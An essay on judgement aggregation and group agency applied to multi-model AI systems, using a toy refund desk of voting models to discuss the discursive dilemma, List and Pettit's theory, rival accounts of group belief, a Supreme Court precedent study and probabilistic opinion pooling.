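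Whoever sets the order of the votes can change the outcome without changing any member's views. List adds that even a fixed order can give members a reason to misstate their views. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* shows that when voters decide one yes-or-no issue at a time, know one another's preferences and vote strategically, the winner can be an outcome that every voter ranks near the bottom. Reordering the issues does not completely prevent this. The result assumes perfectly rational voters, which is a strong assumption for language models, but the power to change the outcome by setting the order does not depend on it. In an ensemble, a line of code may set the order, and the developer who writes it can determine whether the customer gets the money.

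### Finding the closest consistent position

A *distance-based rule* compares whole judgement sets. The distance between two sets is the number of questions on which they differ, and the rule selects the consistent set with the smallest total distance from the members' sets.

In the refund case, the set that accepts all three conditions and pays differs from each model's set on two questions, payment and one condition, so its total distance is 6. A's set differs from B's and C's on two questions each, for a total of 4, and B's and C's sets have the same total. Every other consistent set has a higher total. All three models' sets refuse payment, so the desk refuses, but the rule leaves a three-way tie over which condition failed. To break the tie, the desk must favour one of the models, which violates anonymity, or one of the conditions. The contract case also produces a tie, between the three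 judges' own sets, and there the tie-break decides whether the defendant is liable.

Ties aside, the rule violates systematicity because it decides all the questions together. Its results therefore depend on how the agenda divides up the questions. Starting from the majority verdicts at the refund desk, rejecting a condition adds one disagreement to the total, and paying adds three. If the form lists each condition in four equivalent wordings, rejecting a condition adds four disagreements while paying still adds three, so the rule has the desk pay.

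At least one method for combining learned models makes a similar trade. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) deals with models that give different decisions about the same person, such as a loan applicant, and different recommendations for what that person would have to change to get another decision. The method selects models that give the same decision, and recommendations that are valid for those models. One version provably guarantees this coherence, but it does not always return the majority decision.

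### Letting the models reconsider

The group can also treat its first vote as a straw vote. The members see where the majorities conflict, reconsider and vote again. At the refund desk, one changed vote can be enough for a consistent refusal. If B comes to agree with A that the packaging is damaged, the packaging condition fails by two votes to one. A consistent payment requires two of the models to drop their objections. If only A does, all the conditions pass but B and C still vote to refuse, as in the contract case.

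If the members always revised their votes until the majority verdicts were consistent, the group would in effect have given up universal domain, because combinations of votes that produce inconsistent majorities would never reach the final count. But the process as a whole, from first votes to final verdicts, violates systematicity, since a conflict over payment can change the verdict on the packaging. The members may also fail to resolve the conflict, so such a system needs one of the other rules as a fallback.

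Discussion can also make a group less accurate while making its members more accurate. *The interdependence of social deliberation and judgment aggregation* (Siebe, 2024) presents two theoretical models in which this happens. For example, suppose an application meets all five of a shop's conditions. Member A misjudges one condition, B misjudges two others, and C misjudges the remaining two, so the majority is right about all five. If discussion persuades B and C to adopt A's views, each goes from three correct answers to four, but the majority goes from five to four.

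The evidence on language models gives little reason to rely on revision. In *SLMJury*, every debate among small models scored between 0.69 and 3.29 percentage points below its strongest member judging alone, while the best majority vote beat the best single judge by 0.06 points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares deliberation with voting and reports the contrast stated in its title. Neither result covers models that have been shown a contradiction between their majority positions. Seeing one might prompt better revisions than an ordinary debate does.

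### When majority voting stays consistent

Majority voting produces consistent results without modification if the members' disagreements are sufficiently orderly. List defines a condition called *unidimensional alignment*, which holds if the members can be arranged from left to right so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The dividing point can differ from one proposition to another. The arrangement might run from most liberal to most conservative in politics, or from strict to lenient at a refund desk.

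| | Strict model | Middle model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt? | yes | yes | yes |
| In time? | no | yes | yes |
| Packaging intact? | no | no | yes |
| Pay? | no | no | yes |

The majority verdicts here are the middle model's answers. This holds for any odd number of aligned members, because a majority all on one side must include the middle member. The group is therefore consistent if that member is. With an even number, the group accepts what the two middle members both accept, and when they disagree, the vote is tied and the group has no verdict. List also proves that, on votes of this kind, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity and gives consistent results that are complete except for ties.

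The original refund case fails the condition. Each model is the only one to reject some condition, so each would have to stand at an end of the line, but there are more models than ends. Copies of one model with stricter and looser instructions might well line up, but models that misread different parts of the form would not. Alignment guarantees consistency, though a group without it may still be consistent.

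Alignment restricts only universal domain. With an odd number of members, it makes the group's judgement set on each occasion the same as the middle member's, which removes the feature that made the refund case interesting. The middle member can change between requests, however, so the desk may still follow a behavioural policy over time that no single model follows. List also allows an agenda to be divided into logically unrelated parts, with the members ordered separately for each. Majority voting stays consistent on such an agenda, but the member in the middle on one part need not be in the middle on another. The terms of sale are an extreme case, in which each clause is a separate part and no member holds the resulting package.

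### Commitments over time

So far, the models have voted on all the questions about one request. A refund desk also makes rulings that apply to later requests. Suppose it rules in March that an emailed order confirmation counts as a receipt, with A and B in favour. In June it rules that a slit outer box counts as intact packaging, with A and C in favour. In September a customer applies in time with an emailed confirmation and a slit box. B votes to refuse because of the box and C because of the confirmation, so they outvote A and the desk refuses a refund that its own rulings require it to pay.

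This case has the same structure as the contract case, but the votes are spread over six months. Pettit argues that groups with a common purpose can hardly avoid such conflicts. People often agree on a decision for different reasons, so they may have no shared premises to vote on at the time. But as their decisions accumulate, they eventually imply an answer to a new question. If a majority rejects that answer, the group can either accept it anyway or follow the majority and revoke a past decision. Pettit allows for occasional revocations but thinks a group that always revoked its commitments would lose credibility. List adds that the law may require respect for precedent and that reversing a decision may cost too much.

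When past decisions take priority, the order in which cases arrive can change the policy. Suppose the September customer had come first. The desk would have refused, and the models would later have voted to accept emailed confirmations. Those two decisions would then have implied that a slit box is not intact. Two copies of the same system could therefore end up with contradictory policies because their customers arrived in a different order.

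A system that keeps no record of its rulings cannot follow or revoke them. It would take a fresh vote in September and refuse the refund without detecting the conflict with its March and June rulings. Each model might be consistent and give the same answers all year, so testing the models one by one would not reveal that the system lacks a record. To apply a priority rule, the system needs to store what it decided, in what order, and which decisions are still in force.

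The record must also reach the step that makes the decision. Otherwise a stored ruling could lose its effect, as the Paul persona did when its description dropped out of the model's input. If the system copies the rulings into every model's prompt, each model can state them, including those it voted against. If only the code that combines the votes reads them, the desk can follow its rulings even though none of the voting models could state them.

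## What makes a group's position its own

None of the refund desk's voting models could state its past rulings. Whether those rulings are the desk's own position depends on what it takes for any group to have one. List and Pettit gave the best-known answer, most fully in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They argue that when a group keeps its views consistent, its view on a question often can't be worked out from its members' opinions on that question alone, and that such a group can be an agent in its own right.

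### From consistency to autonomy

The argument runs as follows.

1. An agent needs beliefs and goals that are consistent enough to act on.
2. No acceptable rule guarantees consistency if the group decides each question only from its members' attitudes on that question.
3. So a group agent's attitude on one question depends on its members' attitudes on several questions taken together.
4. Knowing what the members think about a question therefore does not generally tell an observer what the group thinks about it.
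5. In this sense the group's attitudes are autonomous, and an explanation of what the group does has to refer to them.

List and Pettit say that a group's attitudes *supervene* on its members' attitudes, meaning that the group's attitudes could not differ unless the members' attitudes also differed in some way. They deny only that the members' attitudes on each proposition determine the group's attitude on that same proposition. Suppose the court in the contract case votes on whether there was a contract and whether there was a breach, then derives its verdict from the results. Judge 1 considers the defendant liable, Judges 2 and 3 do not, and the court holds the defendant liable. Now suppose that Judge 3, like Judge 2, finds a contract but no breach. Each judge's opinion on liability is the same as before, yet the court now finds for the defendant. The verdict depends on the judges' whole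 judgement sets, not just their opinions on liability.

The link between the first two steps is loose. People hold some inconsistent beliefs without ceasing to be agents, so an agent only has to be consistent enough, and a group without a guarantee of consistency might still be consistent nearly all the time. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives a better reason for requiring the guarantee. He argues that majority voting can lock a group into contradictory attitudes and leave it unable to respond to the problems they cause or to criticism of them. A group that must accept every majority verdict cannot give up a belief when it notices a contradiction, as a person can. On this reading, an agent must be able to repair its views, and a refund desk that only counts votes cannot do this, however rarely its verdicts conflict.

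The theorem also requires the group to take a position on every question, although agents often suspend judgement. List and Pettit's argument does not apply to a refund desk that votes only on whether to pay, but such a desk has no reasons to give the customer. The argument therefore applies mainly to groups that want to justify what they do. Some of those groups also avoid the problem, because majority voting is consistent when the members' disagreements are orderly enough.

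*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a reply to List and Pettit, doubts on empirical grounds that a group's rationality has to depend even on its members' whole sets of attitudes. Systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of its members' behavioural dispositions would probably be enough. Identical copies of a refund desk that keeps records can also adopt contradictory policies when their customers arrive in a different order, which is a further reason for doubt. List and Pettit could answer that the models' past votes account for the difference. They do, but then the models' present attitudes no longer determine what the desk accepts.

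*How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) accepts that groups must often believe things that few of their members believe, but calls the argument for autonomy invalid. A group's belief might still depend in a simple way on its members' attitudes to the same proposition, if those attitudes are weaker than belief. Judges 2 and 3 do not believe that the defendant is liable, but they may accept liability as the court's verdict, and the court's view could consist in that acceptance. List and Pettit replied that members typically accept a group's view after a procedure has produced it, so their acceptance does not explain how the group reached it. The objection is weaker for a system of models, because a model that reads one field of a form and never receives the outcome does not accept the verdict even in this weak sense.

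Even if a group's attitudes are hard to derive from those of its members, showing that they are real takes a further premise. List supplies one in his 2021 paper on group agency and artificial intelligence. He argues that if we cannot explain an organised collective's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as the need for electromagnetic fields in physics is a reason to believe in them. His examples include firms in economics and the two superpowers in models of the Cold War. He excludes pedestrians on a street and workers who strike together, because in those cases the agents are the individuals.

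This argument gives little reason to attribute beliefs to the refund desk. Three votes and a line of code explain each of its decisions, and describing the desk's beliefs would make the explanation longer without improving it. The argument would be stronger for a system with hundreds of models and years of rulings, whose behaviour nobody could follow vote by vote. But the votes would still determine what that system did, so a critic could reply that attributing beliefs to it is only a convenience.

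### Pettit's five elements

A system could be hard to explain and still not be an agent. Pettit's five elements of group agency give a more direct way to examine a system of models.

The first is *purposive flexibility*, the ability to pursue a goal in varied circumstances by forming representations of them. A sunflower that turns with the sun is too limited to count. A robot that finds fallen bottles and glasses on a table and sets them upright, whatever their size or position, is a simple agent. Pettit contrasts a company with strangers on a beach who form a chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done if there had been a life raft. A company has procedures for new situations that stay in place when its staff change. The refund desk can handle any number of forms, but it cannot respond when a customer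 would rather exchange the goods. A multi-model system that could make plans and change its approach when one failed would come much closer to purposive flexibility.

*Acquiescence* means that members knowingly play their parts and accept that others will play theirs. A worker whose only alternative is starvation still acquiesces, so members need not act freely. They also need not want the group to succeed, as long as they foresee that they are contributing, just as a climber foresees a risk to his health without wanting it. Pettit compares an ant or bee colony to an organism made of cells because, although the insects are agents, their colonies run on more or less mechanical behaviour.

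A model that checks packaging without knowing about the refund is like a bee in a hive. If its prompt describes the desk and its role there, it can also describe its contribution, but whether it foresees anything depends on whether language models have beliefs. Pettit's reason for requiring acquiescence is specific to people. They regard what they do for a group as their own action, for which others can hold them responsible, so no group can recruit them by reflex. A system of models without acquiescence might still be the same kind of agent as a beehive.

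The next element, *authorising a voice*, comes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In his simplest case, the members let one spokesperson determine what the group wants and thinks. The spokesperson's statements create the group's attitudes rather than describe existing ones, because the members have undertaken to act accordingly. At the refund desk, the writer only describes the count. If the description is wrong, the reply is false and the count still decides the refund. To authorise the voice, the shop would have to store what the writer tells customers and make later decisions conform to it. Any rule the writer invented would then become a real one, which is a good reason for a shop to limit what the writer can say.

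Pettit has little interest in groups that speak with a dictator's voice, because such a group may just be the dictator with many helpers. Hobbes thought that the majority could speak for the group instead, but the discursive dilemma rules that out. The group therefore has to *construct a voice*. Pettit's main example is a straw vote that the members reconsider if it conflicts with their earlier verdicts. They identify the smallest set of verdicts that produces the conflict and give up at least one verdict in it. A committee could also do the checking, or list the consistent positions for the members to choose from. If nobody will give way, the group fails as an agent and may have to dissolve.

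Software can find the conflict, but something still has to choose which verdict to give up. Pettit regards this as a relatively free and innovative choice by the members, and it is central to his claim that the group has a mind of its own. If a fixed rule always gives up the verdict on payment, the developer has made the choice in advance. If an additional model chooses in each case, that model could state the resulting position, so one component does represent it. If the choice emerges as several models revise their votes in response to one another, it belongs to neither the developer nor an additional model, but the evidence on language models is weakest for this procedure.

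In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) asks how a group agent can form in the first place. On Pettit's theory, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason collectively, but it is hard to see how they could do this as a group unless they were already an agent. A system of models avoids this puzzle because a developer can install the consistency check before the first vote. The system's habit of reasoning collectively then comes from someone outside it.

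The last element is a *capacity for commitment*. Someone who merely reports an intention and then does something else can offer the excuse "I was mistaken about my own mind" or "I changed my mind". In Pettit's terminology, to *avow* an attitude is to give up the first excuse, and to *pledge* it is to give up both. A group with an authorised voice avows whatever it says about itself, because the voice does not rely on evidence about the group's attitudes and so cannot have been misled by it. The group can also pledge an intention when the benefit of being trusted is large enough to keep it from changing its mind.

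Air Canada tried something like the first excuse when it denied liability for its chatbot's words, and the tribunal rejected it. A refund desk could imitate a pledge by storing its promises and checking later decisions against them. But Pettit explains commitment by what the speaker stands to lose, and here the shop bears the loss, which is a reason to count the commitment as partly the shop's.

The authorised voice does the most of the five elements to turn a computed result into an endorsed one, because it makes the system's statements govern its decisions. The constructed voice lets the system correct departures and give reasons that fit together. Commitment keeps a policy in force when it becomes inconvenient. Purposive flexibility and acquiescence do not turn a result into an endorsed one, since an animal can pursue a goal flexibly without endorsing anything, and employees can go along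 with a company that never explains itself. A developer could build rough versions of the voice and the commitment into a refund desk with a record of past replies, a check for contradictions and a rule that replies bind later decisions. Pettit would still have grounds to deny that the desk was a group agent of the human kind, since its voters would not have acquiesced.

### How much the members must hold

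Other philosophers disagree with List and Pettit about how far a group's members must share its position, which matters for deciding whether a system can endorse a policy that none of its components represents.

Jennifer Lackey's account requires the most of a group's members. In *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021), she holds that a group believes something only if a significant share of its operative members believe it and the grounds of their beliefs do not conflict when combined. Operative members are those whose roles give them a say in the matter. One of her arguments uses a case about lying. The directors of a tobacco company know that smoking is dangerous but agree that the company's position will be that it is safe. If a group believes whatever its members jointly adopt as its position, then the company believes that smoking is safe and isn't lying when it tells the public so, which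 seems wrong. On Lackey's account, a system of models could believe something only if the models had beliefs and enough of them believed it, so a policy that no component accepts could not be the system's belief.

The example is also awkward for Pettit, because if a spokesperson's words make it true that the company holds a view, it's hard to see how the spokesperson could lie about what the company thinks. Pettit could reply that the words do this only because the members act on them. A tobacco company that privately plans for lawsuits from sick customers is not acting on the view that smoking is safe. Similarly, if the refund desk's writer announced the two-condition rule while the code required all three conditions, the desk would have a stated policy that it did not endorse. This reply is weaker for a group that acts on its false statement wherever observers can see.

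In *On Social Facts* (1989), Margaret Gilbert argues that a group believes something when its members jointly commit to accept it as a body, whether or not they believe it themselves. Each member openly expresses readiness to commit, and none can withdraw alone. If a member contradicts the position without making clear that the opinion is a personal one, the others may rebuke that member. Software could present a proposed position to every model, record that each agreed, and have the models object when one departed from it. But Gilbert thinks joint commitments create obligations between members, and it is unclear what one model could owe another. Her account also requires each member to know the position, so every model would represent it in the sense of being able to state it.

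Michael Bratman, who works on planning and intention, explains shared intention in terms of what individuals intend. People share an intention when each intends that they act together, each intends to do so through the others' intentions and through plans that fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. They share a policy when they settle on a common way to handle certain recurring questions or weigh certain considerations, although they may support it for different reasons. Models that had the policy and one another's plans in their prompts could reproduce much of this structure. But the policy would then be part of what each model was trying to carry out, so Bratman's account explains how components can share a policy but not how a system can have one that they all lack. Pettit classes the rescue on the beach as shared agency in Bratman's sense but denies that it amounts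 to group agency.

Peter French requires much less of a group's members. In 1979 he argued that a corporation is a moral person because it has an internal decision structure, made up of an organisation chart and rules for recognising when a decision counts as the corporation's. When employees follow these rules and the decision carries out an established policy, the corporation has acted for reasons of its own. The employees need only perform their roles, and models can do that. At the refund desk, the code that assigns the questions and counts the votes is already a simple decision structure, so this part of French's account is easy to satisfy. The established policy is harder, because a desk that only counts votes has no policy to check its decisions against.

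Deborah Tollefsen's *interpretationist* view is that a group has beliefs and goals if treating it as a rational agent makes sense of its behaviour. She requires nothing in particular of the members, so a multi-model system could meet this standard even if its components had no beliefs. List considers the standard too weak. He thinks successful interpretation is evidence of agency, but that an agent must actually have states that work as beliefs and goals, and the capacity to act on them. Tollefsen and List could therefore disagree about a system that was easy to predict as an agent but contained nothing that worked as a belief. Both views allow a system to hold a position that no component represents, because the states or the pattern of behaviour can belong to the whole.

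### List's parallel with artificial intelligence

List developed his view of agency to compare companies with AI systems. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence, with people instead of electronics as the hardware. Group agents and electronic AI systems can both have representations and goals without being individual human beings. Both take in information from several sources and need some consistency as a whole to work well.

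Most of the comparison treats an AI system as a single unit. List says in a note that research on multi-agent systems typically focuses more on how the agents interact than on whether the whole system becomes an agent. More recent work has started to address that question, including a 2026 causal account of collective agency by Jørgensen and colleagues.

List also sees a difference between companies and AI systems. People are parts of a company, so its attitudes supervene on theirs. He uses the impossibility theorems to show that the company's attitudes still do not reduce to those of its members. People typically only design and operate an AI system, so their attitudes influence the system's attitudes but do not constitute them. List therefore sees no need for a similar theorem about AI.

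A multi-model system has features of both cases. Its models belong to it as employees belong to a company, and the theorems apply to any connected questions on which the models vote. Its developers are outside it, as in List's account of AI. The main question about reduction is therefore whether the system's position reduces to its models' judgements. Even if it did, the position would not necessarily be the developers'.

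List compares the designer of an AI system to a parent, who helps shape a child but is not normally responsible for what the child does as an adult. The comparison counts against the developer view, but only for systems above some threshold of autonomy. List allows that less autonomous systems may be best seen as advanced tools, and this surely applies to a refund desk with three voters and a vote count.

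List also separates whose action it is from who is responsible for it. People can share responsibility for what a system does because they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it. These shares may add up to less responsibility than the harm seems to warrant. His example for companies is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry whose sinking in the English Channel in 1987 killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List would hold the company itself responsible, and he tentatively extends the idea to AI. He proposes that regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or someone else takes on the liability.

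### Whether group agents are fictions

Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, accepts the impossibility theorems but denies that groups are agents. He relies on a principle of parsimony, that we should not ascribe more of a mind to a system than its behaviour requires. A group may need a position that differs from its majorities, but individuals, not the group, control how that position comes about. Whoever sets the agenda can influence the outcome, and members can misrepresent their opinions to get a result that suits them better. When members discuss how to resolve a contradiction, the reasoning takes place in their heads.

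Moen does not object to talk of group agents as a useful fiction. Scholars of international relations model countries as if they had desires, without assuming that countries are agents. But he thinks strategic behaviour limits even this use, because it can prevent a group from forming true beliefs.

Moen's argument changes when the members are models that only report what they see on a form, since they have no reason to vote strategically. The developer still controls the agenda, so the argument supports the developer view more than the summary view. But controlling a group's position may not be enough to make it the developer's own. A teacher who chooses what pupils read strongly influences their beliefs, and the beliefs are still the pupils'. Moen could answer that there are independent grounds for thinking pupils have minds, while whether a group has one is the point in dispute.

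Moen thinks the argument for real group agents looks stronger when a group uses a mechanical procedure, such as a vote on the premises, than when its members deliberate, because the procedure rather than the members' reasoning resolves the contradiction. List and Pettit regard the procedure as part of a group mind that reflects on its members' judgements. That description seems too strong for a refund desk, where the code applies the same formula whether or not the votes conflict, without detecting a conflict or weighing ways to resolve it.

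A related objection is that adding up votes cannot produce an attitude at all. Kirk Ludwig, a critic of group minds, holds that each member of a voting body intends to support whatever the majority chooses, and that these individual intentions explain what the body does. In a passage that *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* quotes, he describes a committee's mind as potentially "quite empty except for a handful of thoughts". A person who holds one belief ordinarily holds many others connected to it, whereas a committee may have voted on only a few questions.

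Realists reply that whether a state is an attitude depends on the role it plays, not on how it arose. A verdict that a system prints and forgets does not play the role of a belief, but one that it stores, combines with other verdicts, acts on and gives up when evidence contradicts it comes much closer. Pettit adds that a group agent has attitudes that nobody ever voiced. If it accepts p and "if p then q", it can be expected to have a disposition to infer q, which amounts to a belief that the inference is sound. The refund desk that votes afresh on every question lacks this disposition, as its contradictory majorities show. Ludwig's objection therefore succeeds against that desk, but it is less convincing against a system that draws conclusions from its own past verdicts. Behavioural tests could show whether a system does this.

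### A test on the Supreme Court

*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* tests List and Pettit's claims on the United States Supreme Court. The Court is a good subject because its justices publish their individual reasons and later judges have to work out what it decided.

In *National Mutual Insurance v. Tidewater Transfer* (1949), five of the nine justices upheld a law that let residents of the District of Columbia sue citizens of the states in federal court. Three of the five relied on one ground and two on another, and a majority of the Court rejected each ground. Some later courts followed the justices' votes on the grounds, and others followed the decision to uphold the law.

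The study looked for dilemmas in which a majority agreed on one reason but split over the premises behind it. In a simplified version, five justices agree that a law is valid because Congress had the power to pass it, but three derive that power from one clause of the Constitution and two from another, so neither premise has a majority. The study argues that later judges should give the shared reason and its stated premises equal authority if they treat the Court as a rational agent, but should prefer the shared reason if they treat the Court as a collection of votes.

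An earlier catalogue of 146 dilemmas provided five suitable cases. OpenAI's o3 model then searched public records and proposed 24 cases. Fifteen passed a manual check, including four of the original five, which brought the total to 16. The analysis used 14 of these because the citation database did not yet cover later references to two recent cases. GPT-5 classified each reference to the shared reason or a premise as positive, negative or neutral. The study excluded the neutral references and compared the average scores within each case.

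| Shared reason compared with | Scored higher | Scored lower | Tied | Median difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise of the larger group of justices | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.034 |
| Premise of the justices who agreed only with the result | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.030 |

The study mainly compares the shared reason with the larger group's premise, because those justices announced the decision. If a positive reference counts as +1 and a negative one as −1, a difference of 0.034 amounts to fewer than two extra positive references in every hundred. If there were no real difference, the probability of a result at least this favourable to the shared reason would be about 4% under a test that accounts for the size of the differences, and 7.3% under a simpler test that counts only wins and losses. The shared reason beat both premises in 7 of the 14 cases. For the claim that it tends to beat both, the probability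 is also 7.3%, or 21% if ties count against the claim. The study calls the joint evidence suggestive but not conclusive, yet it concludes that the law treats the Court in an individualist way, which is a strong conclusion to draw from 14 cases.

The difference may have other explanations. According to the study, only the level of support separates the shared reason from its premises, but they also play different roles in the argument. The shared reason is closer to the result, and later judges might cite such reasons more favourably even when the Court is unanimous. A comparison with unanimous rulings would help to show whether they do. Legal doctrine may also contribute. In *Marks v. United States* (1977), the Court told lower courts that when a decision has no majority opinion, the holding is the position of the justices who supported the result on the narrowest grounds. A judge who gives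 a broader premise less weight may be following that instruction.

Much of Pettit's theory would still hold even if the difference were large and certain. On his account, a group whose majorities conflict has a coherent mind only if it constructs one, and justices who publish separate premises and leave the disagreement unresolved have not done so. The study already addresses part of this reply by treating the justices who announce the decision as the Court's spokespersons, whose words should have authority on Pettit's theory. But their colleagues wrote separately because they did not accept the announced premise as the Court's reason. The result would count against a theory on which every decision by an organised group comes with a coherent set of reasons.

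Later judges can discount a premise because the Court publishes who supported it. A customer of the refund desk sees only the reply, so they cannot tell which of its reasons a majority of the models accepted.

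## Averaging the outputs of several models

Unlike voting, averaging the models' probabilities takes into account how sure each model is. The discursive dilemma cannot arise as long as no step rounds those probabilities to a yes or no.

### Linear and geometric pooling

A *pooling rule* takes the probabilities of several models and returns one set of probabilities for the group. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare the main rules. *Linear pooling* takes a weighted average,

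P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A),

where Pᵢ(A) is the probability that model i gives to proposition A, and the weights are fixed, non-negative and add up to 1. If three equally weighted models put the chance that a parcel is open at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the pool puts it at 0.5.

*Geometric pooling* multiplies instead of adding. It starts from complete descriptions of the situation, such as "open and late" or "open and in time". For each description s,

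P(s) = c × P₁(s)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(s)^wₙ,

where c is the number that makes the results add up to 1. If any model considers a description nearly impossible, this pulls its pooled probability down sharply, even when the other models consider it likely.

Probabilities are *coherent* if none is negative, certain truths get 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the separate probabilities whenever A and B exclude each other. A linear pool of coherent models is coherent because each model satisfies P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) for such A and B, and multiplying each model's equation by its weight and adding the results gives the same equation for the pool. A geometric pool is coherent because it assigns probabilities to complete descriptions and makes them add up to 1.

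Linear pooling also settles each proposition using only the models' probabilities for that proposition. For yes-or-no judgements on many connected agendas, only dictatorships meet this condition and a few others, but probabilities allow other rules too. Dietrich and List cite a theorem from the early 1980s showing that, with more than two complete descriptions, linear rules are exactly the rules that settle each proposition separately and adopt any opinion that all members share. The weights must be the same for every proposition, because if a shop took the probability that a parcel is open from one model and the probability that it is sealed from another, the two might not add up to 1.

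Geometric pooling has a different advantage. It gives the same result whether new evidence is taken into account before or after pooling. Suppose two equally weighted models give 0.9 and 0.1 to "the parcel is open", and the customer then sends a photograph that is nine times as likely if the parcel is open. If each model revises its probability by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for doing so, they move to about 0.99 and 0.5. Linear averaging then gives 0.74, but it gives 0.9 if the system averages before taking account of the photograph. Geometric pooling gives 0.9 in either order.

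### Where the contradictions return

A refund desk must pay or refuse, so it has to turn its probabilities into a yes or a no. Suppose the system accepts any proposition with a probability above one half. If the three judges in the contract case are each certain of their findings, the average probabilities are 2/3 for a contract, 2/3 for a breach and 1/3 for both. These probabilities are coherent, but the system would accept that there was a contract, that there was a breach and that there is no liability. Majority voting is the same procedure, since it averages certainties with equal weights and applies a threshold of one half.

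A single coherent model can produce contradictory answers in the same way. If it assigns a probability of 0.7 to each of two independent conditions, it assigns 0.49 to both holding. With a threshold of one half, its answer is yes for each condition but no for both together.

Raising the threshold for accepting propositions prevents some inconsistencies, but larger sets of propositions need higher thresholds. If three propositions conflict only when all three are combined, a threshold of 2/3 rules out accepting all of them. If each had a probability above 2/3, each would be false with a probability below 1/3, so the chance that at least one is false would be below 1, and all three could be true together. Larger sets can still be inconsistent at much higher thresholds. For example, the philosopher Henry Kyburg described a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner. Someone who accepts every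 proposition that is more than 99% likely would accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, and would also accept that one ticket will win.

A higher threshold also leaves more questions undecided. In the contract case, any threshold of 2/3 or more leaves the court without findings, as a unanimity rule does.

These examples weaken any argument that treats inconsistency as a special defect of groups. But the single model gives 0.7 because it is unsure about the facts, while the court's 2/3 comes from judges who are certain and disagree. The pooled number alone does not show whether it reflects uncertainty or disagreement.

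### A correlation that no model accepts

An average of several models' outputs can contain an attitude that none of the models has. Let p be "the customer has a receipt" and q be "the packaging is intact". One model gives p and q each a probability of 0.9, another gives each 0.1, and both treat them as independent.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Model B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
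| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 |

The pool treats p and q as correlated, although both models treat them as independent. If the pool also treated them as independent, it would give "p and q" a probability of 0.25. Once the receipt is found, the pool's probability for intact packaging rises from 0.5 to 0.82, while each model's probability stays the same.

This makes sense for an onlooker who does not know which model to trust. A receipt is evidence that Model A is the better model, and Model A also assigns a high probability to intact packaging. The correlation therefore reflects uncertainty about the models more than facts about receipts, which fits the summary view. But a system that bases refunds on 0.41 acts on a probability that neither model would use.

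Geometric pooling with equal weights gives 0.25 here. But Dietrich and List note that no geometric rule except a dictatorship preserves independence in every case, and they doubt that a rule should, because members may treat two events as independent by accident, without insight into their causes. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized Part two* (Dietrich and List 2014) proposes pooling the probabilities of basic events first and letting these constrain the rest. With p and q as the basic events, each gets 0.5, which leaves "p and q" anywhere between 0 and 0.5. "p and q" gets 0.25 only if the system also keeps the models' shared judgement that p and q are independent. A shop that pays provisionally whenever the chance of a valid claim exceeds 30% would pay under one method and refuse under the other.

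Sometimes the right answer lies outside the range of the members' answers. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, imagines two people who each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. In the urn, 1% of the balls are white and the rest are black, and both people draw white. Each is asked how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Each reasons that the other almost certainly drew black, and answers 1%, so every weighted average of their answers is also 1%. But an observer who knows the set-up can infer from these answers that both drew white, which makes the total two and the right answer 100%.

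The observer needs to know how the two people arrived at their numbers, and an averaging formula leaves that out. The two people would reach the right answer themselves if they heard each other's first answers.

### What an average can express

Thomas Dietterich's *Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (2000) gives three reasons why an ensemble can do better than a single model. Several models may fit the training data equally well, and averaging them reduces the risk of choosing a bad one. Training may also get stuck at a poor solution, and different models get stuck in different places. The third, representational reason is that the right function may be one that no single model of a given kind can express, while a weighted combination of such models comes close to it.

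In the original refund desk, for example, each voter sees one field of the form, so its answer can depend on only one condition. The average of the three votes is 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on how many conditions the customer meets. No model that reads a single field can produce that pattern, however much training it gets, so the components lack the policy in a stronger sense than in the earlier case.

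But a different kind of component could express the policy. In *distillation*, developers train one model to reproduce the outputs of a larger model or an ensemble, and a suitable network can often imitate the ensemble closely. A model that reads all three fields could learn the two-out-of-three rule from just eight cases. The shop could then replace the voters with this model without any customer noticing. If the policy had been the system's own because no component could express it, the replacement would have ended that status even though every decision stayed the same. The voters' inability to express the policy shows their limits, and it gives little reason to think that the desk endorses anything.

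### Mixing word by word

Language models raise a further problem because the usual averaging ensemble, described in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models* (2026), pools their probabilities separately for each token. Sampling from the average is equivalent to picking a model at random, in proportion to its weight, and sampling the token from that model. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) describes linear pooling as a random dictatorship for this reason.

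If the system picked one model per answer, a single model would write each answer. If it picks again at every token, it can switch models in the middle of a sentence. Suppose two models offer compensation in two words. Model A chooses "full" over "store" with a probability of 99%, then "refund" over "credit" with the same probability, whichever word came first. Model B's probabilities are reversed. Alone, A nearly always writes "full refund" and B nearly always writes "store credit", while each writes "full credit" about 1% of the time.

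If one model favours "full refund" and the other "store credit", averaging their outputs word by word gives "full" and "store" a probability of one half each, and does the same for "refund" and "credit". The system then writes "full credit" a quarter of the time. A customer would probably read this as an offer of credit for the whole price, a policy that neither model favours. The system has stated this policy, but nothing else in it acts on the offer or could defend it.

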